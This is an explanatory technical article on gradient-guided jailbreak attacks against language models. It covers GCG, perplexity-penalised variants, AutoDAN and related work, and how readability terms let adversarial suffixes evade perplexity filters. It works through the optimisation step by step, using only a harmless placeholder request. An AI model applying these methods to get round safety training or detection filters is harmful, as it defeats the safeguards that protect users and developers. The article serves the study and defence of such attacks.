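# Gradient-guided jailbreak suffixes that are built to be readable

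## Adversarial suffixes, gradients and perplexity

A jailbreak is an input that leads a language model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand, often as role-play scenarios or other pretexts. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method that uses an optimizer to write them instead. GCG appends a meaningless string, called an adversarial suffix, to the harmful request and changes the string piece by piece until the model becomes likely to comply.

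GCG's suffixes are a jumble of word fragments, code and punctuation. A filter can easily catch them by using a language model to compute how probable each prompt is and blocking the very improbable ones. Later attacks therefore optimize for readable text as well as compliance. *AutoDAN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) writes the suffix one token at a time from left to right. (It is different from the genetic algorithm of the same name by Liu and colleagues.) *FLRT* (Fluent Student-Teacher Redteaming; Thompson and Sklar, 2024) edits a whole prompt and pushes the model to imitate a copy of itself that no longer refuses. Both methods reuse most of GCG's algorithm.

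### Tokens, the chat template and the target response

A language model reads and predicts text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. Vicuna-7B, an open chat model that appears in many of these experiments, has about 32,000. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a longer stretch of text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. Researchers usually take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

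log p(t₁ … tₘ | x) = log p(t₁ | x) + log p(t₂ | x, t₁) + … + log p(tₘ | x, t₁ … tₘ₋₁)

Here x is the text that the model has already received and t₁ … tₘ are the tokens that follow.

Chatbot software places every user message in a chat template before passing it to the model. The template typically consists of a system prompt with general instructions, a marker that opens the user's turn, the message itself, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The user controls only the message. In a suffix attack, the attacker leaves the request unchanged and adds an adversarial suffix after it. As a harmless placeholder, the request might be "Write a poem about a lighthouse" and the suffix "in four short lines".

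The optimizer needs a number that tells it whether one suffix is better than another. Zou and colleagues fix a target response, a compliant opening that repeats the request, such as "Sure, here is a poem about a lighthouse". The attack objective is the log-probability of that opening:

log p(target response | template, request, suffix)

GCG minimizes a loss equal to the negative of this quantity. Thompson and Sklar also divide by the number of target tokens, which does not change which suffix is best for a given target.

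Zou and colleagues target the opening of a response because a harmful request has many possible answers, and targeting one full answer would tie the suffix to a single wording and a single request. They expected that a model that began by agreeing would usually carry on. The target also repeats the request to keep the model on the subject. If the target were only "Sure", a suffix that told the model to forget the request and tell a joke would make that word very likely without eliciting anything harmful. The objective is still a proxy, since some models agree in the first sentence and refuse in the next, a failure that FLRT tries to fix.

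### What a gradient can tell about a token

Attacks of this kind began with images, where the optimization is much easier because pixels are numbers. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each pixel changes, and then adjusts every pixel slightly in the direction that helps the attack. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) note in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* that one to five gradient computations can be enough to attack a vision model. They estimate that GCG takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than image attacks.

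A user cannot type anything halfway between "short" and "long", so the attacker has to replace whole tokens rather than adjust them gradually. Zhu and colleagues also point out that changing one word early in a sentence can alter the meaning of everything after it, while changing one pixel barely affects the picture. The attacker cannot try every possibility either, because a suffix of 20 tokens over a vocabulary of 32,000 allows 32,000²⁰ strings. There are about 640,000 ways to change even a single token in one such suffix.

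A gradient can still help, provided that the attacker takes it with respect to the right object. A one-hot vector represents a token as a list with one entry for each token in the vocabulary: a 1 for the token present and a 0 everywhere else. The model's first operation is to look up the token's embedding, the row of numbers that stands for it inside the network. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, explain why this matters: looking up a row gives the same result as multiplying the one-hot vector by the whole embedding matrix, and a multiplication, unlike a lookup, has a gradient. (Their own purpose is harmless. They search for text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a model.)

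The idea comes from Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, who used it to swap single letters in news items until a classifier filed them under the wrong topic. Write g for the gradient at one position, with one entry per vocabulary token. The estimated effect of a swap is then

change in loss ≈ g(new token) − g(old token)

If the entry for "short" is 0.3 and the entry for "long" is −0.5, replacing "short" with "long" changes the loss by an estimated −0.5 − 0.3 = −0.8. The term g(old token) is the same for every replacement at that position, so the replacements can be ranked by their own entries alone, with the most negative first. One forward pass (running the model on the text) and one backward pass (computing the gradient) give these estimates for every token at every position. Computing the exact effects would take a separate forward pass for each swap.

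The formula is a linear approximation around the current token's embedding, so it can be inaccurate when the replacement token's embedding is far away. Replacing "short" with "long" might raise the loss even if the formula predicts a drop, so a forward pass is needed to check. *GlitchMiner* (2024), a paper on finding tokens that make models malfunction, notes that GCG compensates for these errors by testing large batches of candidates.

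### One iteration of GCG

GCG starts from a placeholder suffix, by default a row of exclamation marks, and improves it one token at a time. Zou and colleagues used a 20-token suffix. With their settings, one iteration runs as follows.

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at each of the 20 positions. For a vocabulary of 32,000 this gives 640,000 entries.
2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most negative entries. That leaves 5,120 possible swaps.
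3. Draw 512 of those swaps at random, and compute the exact loss of each resulting suffix with a forward pass.
4. Adopt the suffix with the lowest exact loss, which differs from the previous suffix in one token, and begin again.

They repeated this 500 times. If the gradient counts as one evaluation, each iteration takes 513 evaluations, for a total of 256,500 on one model or 513,000 on two. Jain and colleagues give the two-model total for the original attack.

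GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist token swaps, then chooses the one with the lowest exact loss. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) describes a variant of GCG that replaces the computed gradient with a prediction that takes less compute. The prediction can be imprecise because the exact loss still determines which swap is chosen. Even with a good shortlist, an iteration can end with a higher loss than it began with, because GCG compares the 512 candidates only with one another and not with the suffix they came from.

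To make a universal suffix, one that works on many requests, Zou and colleagues sum the gradients and losses over several requests. They start with one request and add the next only when the suffix succeeds on all the earlier ones. The procedure needs the weights of the model under attack, called the victim model, to compute the gradients. However, an attacker can optimize a suffix against open models and then try it on a closed one.

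None of these steps measures how readable the suffix is. If two tokens raise the probability of the target response equally, GCG is no more likely to choose the one that makes sense. The variant GCG-reg adds a perplexity penalty to the exact comparison, and AutoDAN accounts for readability in both the shortlist and the exact comparison.

### AdvBench and the attack success rate

Zou and colleagues built the AdvBench benchmark to measure how often the attack works. It contains 500 harmful strings, which the attacker must get the model to output word for word, and 500 harmful behaviours, phrased as instructions, for which any genuine attempt to comply counts as a success. Later work mostly uses the instructions, and Thompson and Sklar count 520 of them.

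The attack success rate is the share of requests that the victim model answers under attack. A program can check the output exactly for the strings, but for the behaviours a person or program has to judge whether a reply amounts to compliance. A success rate means little without the judging method, which differs between the papers. Zhu and colleagues mostly search the reply for stock refusal phrases, while Thompson and Sklar use another language model, GPT-4o, as the judge.

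GCG's success rate also depends on whether the attacker optimizes a separate suffix for each behaviour or one universal suffix. Against Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model with strong safety training, separate suffixes succeeded on 56% of 100 behaviours. A universal suffix, which Zou and colleagues optimized on 25 behaviours and tested on 100 new ones, succeeded on 84%, although one would expect suffixes tailored to each behaviour to do better. On Vicuna-7B the rates were nearly equal, at 99% for separate suffixes and 98% for a universal one.

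The harmful strings give the clearest evidence that GCG's search method matters, because success is an exact match and needs no judge. AutoPrompt, a 2020 method, also uses gradients to shortlist tokens, but it picks one position in advance and tries replacements only there. With the same number of candidates per iteration, GCG got Llama-2-7B-Chat to output the exact string in 57% of cases, compared with 3% for AutoPrompt.

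### Perplexity

The attack objective measures what the suffix does to the model's answer. Perplexity measures the suffix itself. For a text of n tokens, Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, give the standard definition:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)] )

Perplexity is calculated by averaging the logarithms of each token's probability given the tokens before it, changing the sign, and exponentiating the result. For a suffix, the probabilities are also conditional on the request before it.

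Suppose each word of the placeholder suffix "in four short lines" is one token, and a model gives the four tokens probabilities of 0.1, 0.02, 0.25 and 0.5. Their natural logarithms are −2.30, −3.91, −1.39 and −0.69, which average −2.07, so the perplexity is exp(2.07), or about 8. This is the same average uncertainty as a choice among eight equally likely tokens. If an unrelated token with a probability of one in a million replaces "lines" and the other three probabilities stay the same, the perplexity rises to about 211. A single improbable token can raise the perplexity this much because the suffix is short.

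Reading perplexity as a number of equal choices makes uniform guessing a natural reference point. A guesser that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would give every text a perplexity of exactly 32,000. Zhu and colleagues optimized GCG suffixes against Vicuna-7B and measured their perplexity with the larger Vicuna-13B. The mean over five runs was 287,884, about nine times the vocabulary size, so Vicuna-13B assigns such text a lower probability than uniform guessing would. For a 20-token suffix with exactly that perplexity, the factor of nine compounds at each token, making the whole string about 10¹⁹ times less likely than under uniform guessing.

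A trained model can do worse than blind guessing because the probabilities at each position must sum to one, so giving more to plausible continuations leaves less for the rest. After "in four short", a few words such as "lines" and "verses" might share most of the probability, which leaves thousands of tokens far below 1/32,000. GCG can pick from those tokens. Tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary would typically have a perplexity above 32,000 for the same reason, so GCG's suffixes for Vicuna-7B have perplexities similar to those of random strings.

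Some GCG suffixes are less extreme. With the same measuring model, Zhu and colleagues tested suffixes optimized against two other open models and found a mean perplexity of 615,979 for Guanaco-7B but only 8,603 for Pythia-12B. Even the lower mean is far above 126, the median for ordinary user prompts in their sample.

Perplexities measured with different models are not comparable, as *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) stresses. Low perplexity also does not guarantee that a prompt makes sense. Alon and Kamfonas found values below 18 for prompts that still contained GCG's initial row of exclamation marks, because after a few exclamation marks the next one is easy to predict.

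A perplexity filter computes the perplexity of each incoming prompt and flags those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more innocent prompts. Alon and Kamfonas tested the idea within months of GCG's publication, using GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to measure some 1,400 GCG prompts and about 175,000 ordinary ones. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts scored above 1,000, and the best single threshold was 997. But some ordinary prompts, especially short ones and those with code, mathematics or words from other languages, scored ten times higher than the attacks. A classifier that also considered prompt length removed most of these false alarms, since GCG prompts are long and many of the misflagged prompts were very short. Jain and colleagues added a windowed version, which scores short stretches of the prompt separately so that it can detect a garbled suffix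 even when the rest of the prompt is readable. None of these methods helps against attacks that read like ordinary prose. Alon and Kamfonas's classifier caught about 96% of the machine-generated prompts in its test set but missed all 23 of the jailbreaks that people had written by hand.

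## Adding a fluency penalty to a suffix of fixed length

The simplest way to try to make GCG's suffixes readable is to keep its search and fixed suffix length, but add a weighted penalty to the loss that grows with the suffix's perplexity. An attacker facing a perplexity filter would probably try this first, but it mostly failed. With a small weight, a windowed filter still caught most of the suffixes, and with a larger weight, the suffixes stopped working.

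### Readability before GCG

GCG's two steps, a shortlist by gradient and then an exact comparison, come from *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020), a method for finding out what models that fill in missing words had learned in training. The method adds a few "trigger" tokens and a blank to an input such as a film review. It searches for triggers that lead the model to fill the blank with a word matching the correct label, positive or negative. At each step it shortlists 10 or 100 replacements for one trigger token and keeps the best.

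The score rewards only correct labels. The best triggers for the model RoBERTa were "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", with which it classified 91.4% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for a prompt the researchers wrote by hand. Gibberish therefore also arises outside jailbreaks. Readable strings are a tiny fraction of all possible strings, so a search that scores only a prompt's effect will rarely end on one.

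Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, added a term for readability. Their algorithm, ARCA, is meant to uncover bad behaviour before a model's release. It searches for a prompt x and an output o together, maximizing

φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x)

Here φ measures how well the pair fits the behaviour the auditor is looking for, and the second term makes sure that the model produces the output. For example, if φ requires the name of a US senator, one solution is the prompt "Obama challenger", which GPT-2 completes with "Mitt Romney".

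ARCA ranks candidate tokens differently from AutoPrompt. It averages the gradients at several random tokens, because a linear estimate made at the current token is less accurate for candidates whose embeddings are farther away. For output tokens, it also computes each candidate's exact probability given the preceding text, which takes one forward pass for the whole vocabulary. Jones and colleagues point out that this probability can't be obtained from the gradient. The gradient at a token reflects only that token's effect on later ones, so it is zero for the last output token.

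ARCA was tested on GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J. One task was to find prompts that GPT-2 would complete with a given toxic phrase of three tokens. For phrases that at least one method elicited, ARCA succeeded 58% of the time and AutoPrompt 29%. When the target was a senator's name, the rates on GPT-2 were 72% and 58%.

Many of these prompts were gibberish too. To get more natural ones, Jones and colleagues added the average log-probability of the prompt's own tokens, where m is the prompt's length:

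φ_perp(x) = 1/(m−1) × [log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₘ | x₁ … xₘ₋₁)]

The readability term φ_perp(x) is the negative logarithm of the perplexity of the prompt x, leaving out the first token. If the auditor fixes the output o in advance, the search maximizes a weighted sum of this term and the attack objective, log p(o | x). The experiments gave the readability term a weight of 0, 0.5 or 1, and some also fixed the prompt's opening words, such as "She said".

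They used the fluency term only to produce examples for discussion. The success rates come from runs without it, so they do not show how much the term lowers success. The prompts were very short, at two to eight tokens in the toxic-phrase experiments. Zhu and colleagues say the readable ones had at most three tokens, which they argue is too short for a jailbreak. GPT-2 and GPT-J also had no safety training to overcome.

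### Perplexity in GCG's loss

Jain and colleagues tried the penalty on GCG itself, to see whether an attacker who knew about a perplexity filter could get past it. They replaced GCG's loss with

loss = (1 − α) × L_target + α × L_ppl

where L_target is the original loss and L_ppl is the perplexity term. At α = 0 this is ordinary GCG, and at α = 1 the search ignores the target response altogether. They tried weights of 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, and measured success on 100 AdvBench requests by checking the replies for a list of stock refusal phrases.

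The plain filter's threshold was the highest perplexity of any unmodified AdvBench request, so every request would pass without a suffix. The windowed filter applied the same rule to stretches of ten tokens. Ordinary GCG suffixes succeeded on 79% of requests against Vicuna-7B and 96% against Guanaco-7B, but none of them passed either filter. The filters also flagged 6% and 9% of ordinary instructions on average.

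As the weight α rose, the success rate fell quickly, until requests with a suffix succeeded less often than requests without one. The largest α at which the attack still had any effect was 0.1. At that value, almost all suffixes passed the plain filter, but only about a fifth passed the windowed one. Jain and colleagues report that the attack at this α was about as effective as sending the request alone.

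Shortening the suffix helped somewhat. These are the averages at α = 0.1:

| Suffix length | Attack success rate | Passed the windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 32% | 17% |
| 10 tokens | 52% | 32% |
| 5 tokens | 34% | 27% |

With no suffix, Guanaco-7B answered 31% of the requests and Vicuna-7B answered 5%. Even at the best length, at most 32% of the attacks can have both succeeded and passed the filter. Ten tokens did better than twenty, even though a longer suffix gives the attacker more freedom. A longer suffix also enlarges the space that the same number of evaluations has to cover, and Jain and colleagues note that a partly random search like GCG's does not always benefit from this tradeoff.

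Jain and colleagues attribute these results to the optimizer, which could not handle both terms at once, and they allow that better optimizers might change the results. A scarcity of readable jailbreaks seems an unlikely explanation, since people had been writing them by hand for months. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) supports their reading. It tested the best attacks of the time on cases where an adversarial input was guaranteed to exist, and they still failed to find it. Those attacks predate GCG, so the result doesn't measure GCG's own strength, but it shows that a failed search is weak evidence of a safe model.

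### Why GCG-reg fails

Zhu and colleagues used a version of the penalty, GCG-reg, as a baseline for AutoDAN. They describe it in words, which amount to the following loss:

loss = −log p(target response | template, request, suffix) + w × log perplexity(suffix)

They set w to 0.1, following Jain and colleagues, whose version also multiplies the first term by 0.9, which hardly changes the balance between the terms. The other settings are the same as GCG's. The penalty applies only in the exact comparison, so the shortlist still comes from the gradient of the attack objective alone.

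The penalty lowers perplexity. On Vicuna-7B, the mean fell from 287,884 to 1,143, still above the threshold of 884 in Zhu and colleagues' filter. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG-reg's suffixes had a high mean perplexity of 16,693 and never succeeded, even on the request they were optimized for. GCG without the penalty succeeded 33% of the time on that request, but the reported mean and spread match what one success in three runs would give, so this comparison is weak.

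The penalty has little effect on a single comparison. Suppose that a swap replaces a word of probability 0.25 with a token of probability one in a million, and that the other tokens' probabilities stay the same. The log-probability drops by 12.4, which adds 0.62 to the log perplexity when averaged over the suffix's 20 tokens. The weight of 0.1 reduces that to 0.06, so a swap to gibberish still lowers the total loss if it lowers the attack loss by more than 0.06. A larger weight would correct this, but in Jain and colleagues' experiment the attack stopped working at the next weight they tried, 0.2.

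Zhu and colleagues give two reasons why a better weight would not be enough. The first is that changing an early token affects the probability of the words after it. If "four" is replaced with "one" in the placeholder suffix "in four short lines", the result is "in one short lines", where "lines" is now improbable although it hasn't changed. Reaching the readable version, "in one short line", takes two swaps, but GCG changes one token per iteration, so the exact comparison evaluates only the ungrammatical intermediate version and penalizes it. Longer rewordings, such as "as a letter to a friend", would have to pass through many such versions. GCG's starting row of exclamation marks adds to the difficulty because it is so predictable that the first swaps will tend to raise the perplexity.

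The other reason is that the shortlist may contain no readable tokens. GCG-reg applies its penalty only to candidates shortlisted using the attack gradient, which doesn't account for whether a token fits the sentence. Suppose that ten tokens would read naturally at each of the 20 positions. That makes 200 readable swaps out of 640,000 possible ones. If the gradient is unrelated to readability, the 512 candidates in an iteration will include 512 × 200 / 640,000 = 0.16 readable swaps on average, or about one every six iterations. Even when a readable swap is among the candidates, one of the other 511 may be selected instead because it does more for the attack.

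Including the penalty in the gradient would not fully solve this. By Jones and colleagues' argument, the gradient at a position would reflect how a new token affects the probability of later tokens, but not how probable the new token is given the words before it. After "in four short", the search could not determine from the gradient that "lines" is a likely next word and a stray bracket is not.

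Zhu and colleagues argue for both causes but test neither on GCG-reg. They illustrate the shortlist problem with a single position, where nearly all of the five tokens ranked highest by the attack gradient were unreadable. Work on ARCA provides somewhat better evidence from a related problem. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues searched for inoffensive prompts that a model would complete with toxic text, without fixing that text in advance. Every output token then had to be one that the model would actually write at that point. AutoPrompt, which shortlists by gradient alone, never found a valid pair of prompt and output, while ARCA found them reliably. Jones and colleagues attribute ARCA's success to the exact next-token probabilities in its ranking. AutoDAN also uses next-token probabilities when it shortlists tokens for the attack text.

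### A fluency term with a restricted vocabulary

The penalty is still in use. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sirens' Whisper*, study attacks on models that take spoken input, where a suffix has to survive being read aloud and transcribed. GCG's word fragments and punctuation do not. Their loss is

loss = L_adv + λ × L_sem

L_sem = −(1/H) × [log p(s₁ | context) + … + log p(s_H | context, s₁ … s_H₋₁)]

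L_adv is the negative log-probability of the target response, as in GCG, and s₁ … s_H are the suffix's tokens, with H = 20 in the experiments. The context is all the text before the suffix. L_sem is thus the logarithm of the suffix's perplexity, and the full formula is the same as GCG-reg's but with an adjustable weight.

The search is different. Ling and colleagues exclude every token that is unpronounceable or that they class as semantically irrelevant by giving it an infinite loss. The remaining candidates can be spoken, but they may not fit the sentence. The search starts from suffixes that worked before and that speech recognition transcribed well, instead of a row of exclamation marks. It can change several positions at once, and it sometimes accepts a worse suffix to reach a better one later. Ling and colleagues introduced the simultaneous changes to save computation, but these changes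 should also make it easier to move from one readable phrase to another without passing through an ungrammatical one.

*Sirens' Whisper* measured intelligibility by converting complete prompts to speech, transcribing the speech, and computing the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the original. GCG's prompts often scored above 0.75 and sometimes above 1, which is possible because added words count as errors. Two methods that write ordinary prose without gradients, PAIR and the genetic algorithm of Liu and colleagues, stayed below 0.05. The paper's own prompts had the lowest rate of all.

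This is a large improvement on GCG, but the comparison is between whole methods, so it does not isolate the effect of the fluency term. The restricted vocabulary and the choice of starting suffixes both favour words that transcribe well, and each prompt also contains a handwritten template that presumably transcribes well whatever the suffix. A low word error rate does not mean that the text makes sense, since a list of unrelated common words could also score well.

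## How AutoDAN chooses one token

GCG-reg struggles partly because a swap in the middle of a suffix can spoil the words after it. A method that works only on the last token avoids this. AutoDAN, which Zhu and colleagues presented at the language-modelling conference COLM in 2024, adds tokens to the end of the suffix one at a time and leaves the earlier ones alone. (The genetic algorithm that Liu and colleagues published under the same name recombines jailbreaks that people have already written, while AutoDAN starts with an empty suffix.)

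For each new position, AutoDAN takes the following inputs:

- the request and the chat template around it
- the suffix so far, which stays fixed
- a token that fills the new position for now, at first a random one
- the target response

AutoDAN first fills the position with a provisional token, because a gradient measures the effect of changing a particular text. Preliminary selection then uses an approximate score to shortlist 512 tokens from the vocabulary. Fine selection scores each one exactly and draws one at random, favoring tokens with better scores. AutoDAN repeats both steps until the same token scores highest twice, then moves to the next position.

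### The two objectives at one position

Write c for all the text before the new position, which consists of the opening of the chat template, the request and the suffix so far. Write x for a candidate token and "end" for the part of the template between the user's message and the reply. The two objectives are

attack objective: log p(target response | c, x, end)

readability objective: log p(x | c)

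Both probabilities come from the victim model. The readability objective leaves out the end of the template because it measures only how well x follows the text before it. That text includes the request, so the suffix has to read as a continuation of the request. A sentence that made sense only by itself would score badly at its first word.

Since x is the last token of the suffix, only its own probability matters for readability. A language model predicts each token from the earlier text alone, so the forward pass that computes the attack objective also gives this probability.

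To write a universal suffix, Zhu and colleagues average the logarithmic objectives over several requests. In most of their experiments they used 25.

### Preliminary selection

Computing the attack objective exactly for every candidate would take about 32,000 forward passes per position. AutoDAN therefore estimates it from the gradient, as GCG does, and adds the exact readability objective. This is equation 3 in the paper:

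preliminary score(x) = w₁ × g(x) + log p(x | c)

Here g(x) is the entry for token x in the gradient of the attack objective with respect to the one-hot vector at the new position. The objective is a log-probability, so the best entries are the most positive, whereas GCG uses the gradient of a loss, where the best entries are the most negative. The weight w₁ can be any non-negative number, and Zhu and colleagues set it to 3. The 512 tokens with the highest scores form the shortlist.

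In this example, the placeholder request is "Write a poem about a lighthouse" and the suffix so far is "in four short". The probabilities and gradient entries below are invented.

| Candidate | Probability | Log-probability | Gradient entry | Score at w₁ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "lines" | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.1 | −0.39 |
| "verses" | 0.2 | −1.61 | 0.6 | 0.19 |
| "sentences" | 0.02 | −3.91 | 1.2 | −0.31 |
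| a stray bracket | 0.000001 | −13.82 | 1.5 | −9.32 |

If the shortlist had room for two tokens, ranking by gradient alone would select the bracket and "sentences". Ranking by readability alone would select "lines" and "verses", the two candidates that help the attack least. The combined score selects "verses" and "sentences". To overtake "sentences", the bracket would need a gradient entry above 4.5, which is three times its actual value.

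Zhu and colleagues show the same effect in a figure for one real position, the one where the gradient alone ranked mostly unreadable tokens highest. The top five tokens ranked by readability alone read well but hardly helped the attack, while the top five ranked by both objectives, with w₁ = 3, did reasonably well on each.

The figure is good evidence for including readability but weaker evidence for including the gradient. AutoDAN shortlists 512 tokens rather than five, so a shortlist based on probability alone may well include some that help the attack, and the exact comparison could then find them. The gradient matters most for tokens that are plausible but not very common at that point, since probability alone might leave them off the shortlist.

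In *AutoDAN*, the pseudocode for this step has a minus sign in front of the gradient, which contradicts equation 3. If followed literally, the pseudocode would favour tokens that make the target response less likely. In the lighthouse example, "lines" would come first because it helps the attack least. The equation must be right, since the text describes the gradient as a guide towards tokens that achieve the jailbreak. The appendix's pseudocode for tuning w₁ also adds the gradient, as equation 3 does.

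The minus sign is probably left over from a version written in terms of a loss. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) restates AutoDAN's score as minus the gradient of a loss plus the log-probability of the token. When the loss is the negative log-probability of the target response, the two minus signs cancel, giving equation 3.

GCG spreads its 512 candidates over all 20 positions of its suffix, an average of about 26 per position, while AutoDAN uses all 512 for one position. AutoDAN also adds the provisional token to the shortlist if it is not already there. The best candidate is therefore always at least as good as the provisional token, which GCG does not guarantee, though AutoDAN's random draw may still pick a worse one.

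### Fine selection

The gradient gives only a linear estimate, so AutoDAN next puts each shortlisted token into the prompt and runs the victim model. Equation 4 in the paper gives the exact score:

fine score(x) = w₂ × log p(target response | c, x, end) + log p(x | c)

Zhu and colleagues set w₂ to 100. The score that uses w₂ has the same form as the preliminary score, but with the exact attack objective in place of the gradient entry. If the linear approximation were perfect, the two scores would rank tokens identically whenever w₁ and w₂ were equal.

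The two steps use very different weights because, as Zhu and colleagues explain, the values of the attack objective have different scales in each. The scales may differ because the linear estimate exaggerates large gains, since the probability of the target response need not keep rising at the same rate far from the provisional token. A smaller weight on those estimates would then keep them from crowding readable tokens out of the shortlist.

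Fine selection has to consider readability again because the shortlist always holds 512 tokens, even at positions where few tokens would read naturally. Zhu and colleagues give the example of "by inject", after which almost the only natural continuation is "ing". About 500 of the shortlisted tokens are bound to read badly there. If fine selection considered only the attack objective, it would probably choose one of them because there are so many.

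Fine selection also has to use the attack objective again. Otherwise, it would sample ordinary text from the shortlist, and the target response would influence the suffix only through the gradient, which helps determine the shortlist.

### Sampling at a temperature

AutoDAN does not always take the token with the highest fine score. It turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function and draws one token:

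probability of choosing x = exp(fine score(x) / τ) / sum of exp(fine score / τ) over the shortlist

The temperature τ controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. As τ approaches zero, the highest-scoring token is always chosen, while a very high τ makes all the shortlisted tokens about equally likely. Language models usually generate text by the same kind of draw, and with w₂ = 0 and τ = 1 the formula reduces to ordinary sampling from the shortlisted tokens. Zhu and colleagues use τ = 1. They sample so that repeated runs will produce different suffixes. They also record the top-scoring token, which is needed for the outer loop's stopping test.

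Williams and colleagues used the same two steps for a different task, finding text prompts that match a given image. They replaced the attack objective with a measure of how well the text fits the image, computed by a model called CLIP. CLIP does not predict text, so they took the readability objective from GPT-2 and combined the scores using an approximate mapping between the two models' embeddings. In AutoDAN, the victim model supplies both objectives. In one variant, Williams and colleagues gave every token the same probability, so that only the gradient affected the ranking. They also kept the candidate with the lowest exact loss instead of drawing one at random, and used beam search to carry five partial prompts forward at once.

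### How the balance changes with the number of plausible next words

Some positions in a sentence, such as the one after "by", leave many choices open, and others, such as the one after "by inject", almost none. Entropy measures this difference:

entropy = −(sum of p(x | c) × log p(x | c) over the vocabulary)

Entropy is zero when one token is certain and highest when all tokens are equally likely. An attacker wants to use high-entropy positions, where many tokens read well and one of them may help the attack, and leave low-entropy positions alone. Zhu and colleagues argue that adding the two objectives achieves this without adjusting their weights.

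An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the shortlist contains only four tokens, A to D, with w₂ = 100 and τ = 1. The target log-probabilities are the same in both cases, but the tokens' own probabilities differ.

| Token | Target log-probability | Own probability, high entropy | Chance of selection | Own probability, low entropy | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.80 | 0.10 | 3% | 0.97 | 85% |
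| B | −1.79 | 0.08 | 6% | 0.01 | 2% |
| C | −1.78 | 0.06 | 13% | 0.005 | 3% |
| D | −1.76 | 0.05 | 78% | 0.002 | 10% |

D helps the attack most. Its target log-probability is 0.04 higher than A's, which becomes a 4-point advantage after multiplying by the weight of 100. At the high-entropy position, A is only twice as probable as D, so A's readability advantage is log 2, or 0.69 points. D has the higher total, and AutoDAN usually picks it. At the low-entropy position, A is 485 times as probable as D, so A's readability advantage is 6.18 points. That exceeds D's 4-point advantage, so AutoDAN usually picks A.

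A lower temperature makes AutoDAN more likely to choose the highest-scoring token. At the high-entropy position, the chance of choosing D would be 97% with τ = 0.5 and 53% with τ = 2. At the low-entropy position with τ = 1, AutoDAN still chooses one of the three unlikely tokens about 15% of the time. If a suffix had ten such positions, the chance of choosing the natural token at all ten would be 19%.

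Zhu and colleagues compare this behaviour with a published method for watermarking a model's output, which adds a constant to the scores of certain tokens. This too can change which token is chosen when several are about equally likely, but has little effect when one is nearly certain. AutoDAN instead adds an amount that depends on how much each token helps the attack.

They illustrate the claim by comparing the five top-ranked tokens with and without the attack objective. Only one of the five most readable tokens stayed in the top five at high entropy, compared with four at low entropy. This is the expected pattern, but counting the top five is a rough measure. When one token has nearly all the probability, the other four are already poor continuations, so it matters more whether the leading token stays first.

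The adaptation also depends on how much the attack objective varies between candidates. With a weight of 100, a token that raises the target log-probability by 0.01, making the target response about 1% more likely, can be 2.7 times less probable than another token and still tie with it. At the low-entropy position, D's target log-probability is 0.04 higher than A's and would need to be only 0.062 higher to overcome A's advantage. Raising it from −1.76 to −1.73 would increase D's chance of selection from 10% to 68%, while the probability of the target response would rise only from 17.2% to 17.7%.

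A single word could easily have a larger effect than that on one request, but averaging over many requests makes large differences less common. If a token raises the target log-probability by 1 on one of 25 requests and has no effect on the others, the average rises by 0.04, exactly D's advantage over A. But a token that helps with every request keeps its full advantage. So adding the two objectives keeps near-certain words intact only when the alternatives help the attack modestly, and a token with a large enough effect can break up even "inject" and "ing".

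### The score as Bayes' rule

The fine score also has a simple interpretation in terms of probability. Suppose that a user's message has reached c, that the next token follows the victim model's own probabilities, and that the message then ends and the model replies. If the reply opens with the target response, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the token was x:

p(x | c, target response) ∝ p(target response | c, x, end) × p(x | c)

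The right-hand side is only proportional (∝) to the left because it has not yet been divided by its sum over all tokens. The logarithm of the right-hand side is the fine score with w₂ = 1. In that score, the readability objective is the logarithm of the prior, which is the token's probability before the target response is seen, and the attack objective is the logarithm of the likelihood, which is the probability of the target response given the token. With w₂ = 1 and τ = 1, AutoDAN would sample shortlisted tokens in proportion to how likely each was to have come before the target response.

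A weight of 1, which corresponds to Bayes' rule, would make the attack weak. At the high-entropy position in the example, it would raise D's chance of selection from 17.2%, based on readability alone, to only 17.7%. The target response is almost as likely after A as after D, so it is weak evidence of which token came before.

At a weight of 100, the probability of choosing x is proportional to

p(target response | c, x, end)¹⁰⁰ × p(x | c)

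Bayes' rule would give this result if the model had replied to the same message 100 times independently and every reply had opened with the target response. D makes the target response only 4% more likely than A does, but over 100 replies this becomes a factor of about 55, while the prior still counts only once.

The temperature τ controls how random the draw is. Dividing the score by τ raises both the likelihood and the prior to the power 1/τ, so the same token still scores highest. Only the weight w₂ changes how much readability the attacker gives up for a given gain.

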